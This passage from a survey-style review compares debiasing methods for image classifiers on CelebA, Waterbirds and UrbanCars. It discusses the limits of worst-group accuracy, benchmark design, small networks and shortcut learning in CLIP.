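
BAdd and separate heads were within one point of each other in average accuracy on all three datasets. BAdd had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds, and separate heads had higher worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. MAVias, which uses large pretrained models to infer likely biases and needs no attribute labels, was the best method on Waterbirds.

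The comparison includes no model trained the ordinary way, so it does not show how much any method helped. GroupDRO also did far worse than in other papers. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 66.4% here, compared with 90.6% in the table in *BAdd*. Sarridis and colleagues say GroupDRO failed on UrbanCars because it was designed for a single attribute, but Waterbirds has only one misleading cue, the background, so poor settings or a faulty implementation are more likely explanations.

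They recommend worst-group accuracy because it can reveal differences that an average hides. Li and colleagues object that, on UrbanCars, this metric covers only images in which both cues mislead and does not show which cue caused the failure. Reporting accuracy for every group would address both concerns.

An independent test by Tan and colleagues was less favourable. For wavy hair in CelebA, the difference in accuracy between men and women was 6.8 points after ordinary training, 6.9 with separate heads, 6.9 with the adversarial method LAFTR and 7.4 with FSCL. None of the three methods narrowed the difference, although a difference in accuracy is not an equalized-odds gap. The test did not include BAdd.

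### Limits of the benchmarks

CelebA has 38 attributes besides "Male" and "Young", so a prediction task can be paired with gender or age in 76 ways. Zhang and colleagues report results for seven of these pairs across two papers. For the six in their 2022 paper, they chose tasks where ordinary training was visibly unfair, so those results provide little evidence about mildly skewed tasks, where separate heads often failed to help. Most of the target attributes are also subjective, and a labeller may judge nose size by different standards for men and women.

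The labels for protected attributes are coarse. Every experiment on gender used two values, and the proxy experiments reduced age to two groups. Wang and colleagues leave open what to do when an attribute has no distinct categories, or when developers have not noticed that it is correlated with the task. Proxy features, BAdd and separate heads all require developers to name the attribute in advance.

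Many of the skews are artificial. *BAdd* criticises benchmarks in which a single attribute is linked equally strongly to every class, though most of its own results come from such benchmarks. In the full CelebA dataset, by contrast, hair colour, earrings, lipstick and make-up are all linked to gender, to different degrees.

According to *BiasFlow* (2026), a high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that an encoder ignores the attribute. In its experiments, worst-group accuracy with the encoder from GroupDRO was only 40.7%, compared with 64.1% when training also regularised the encoder.

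The networks are small and old by current standards. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and checked one task with VGG-16, where the remaining gap was similar (5.8 points against 5.2). The BAdd and GMBM experiments used ResNets and small digit classifiers. None of these experiments included large vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

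Models like CLIP also learn shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested CLIP without further training and found that adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. They found similar watermarks in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP. A designer could attach a proxy feature to CLIP's encoding and train a new head, but if the encoder stays frozen, the proxy can change only the head's weights. The method would then work much like Train Then Mask on a table of fixed features, and the encoding would contain as much information about gender as before.
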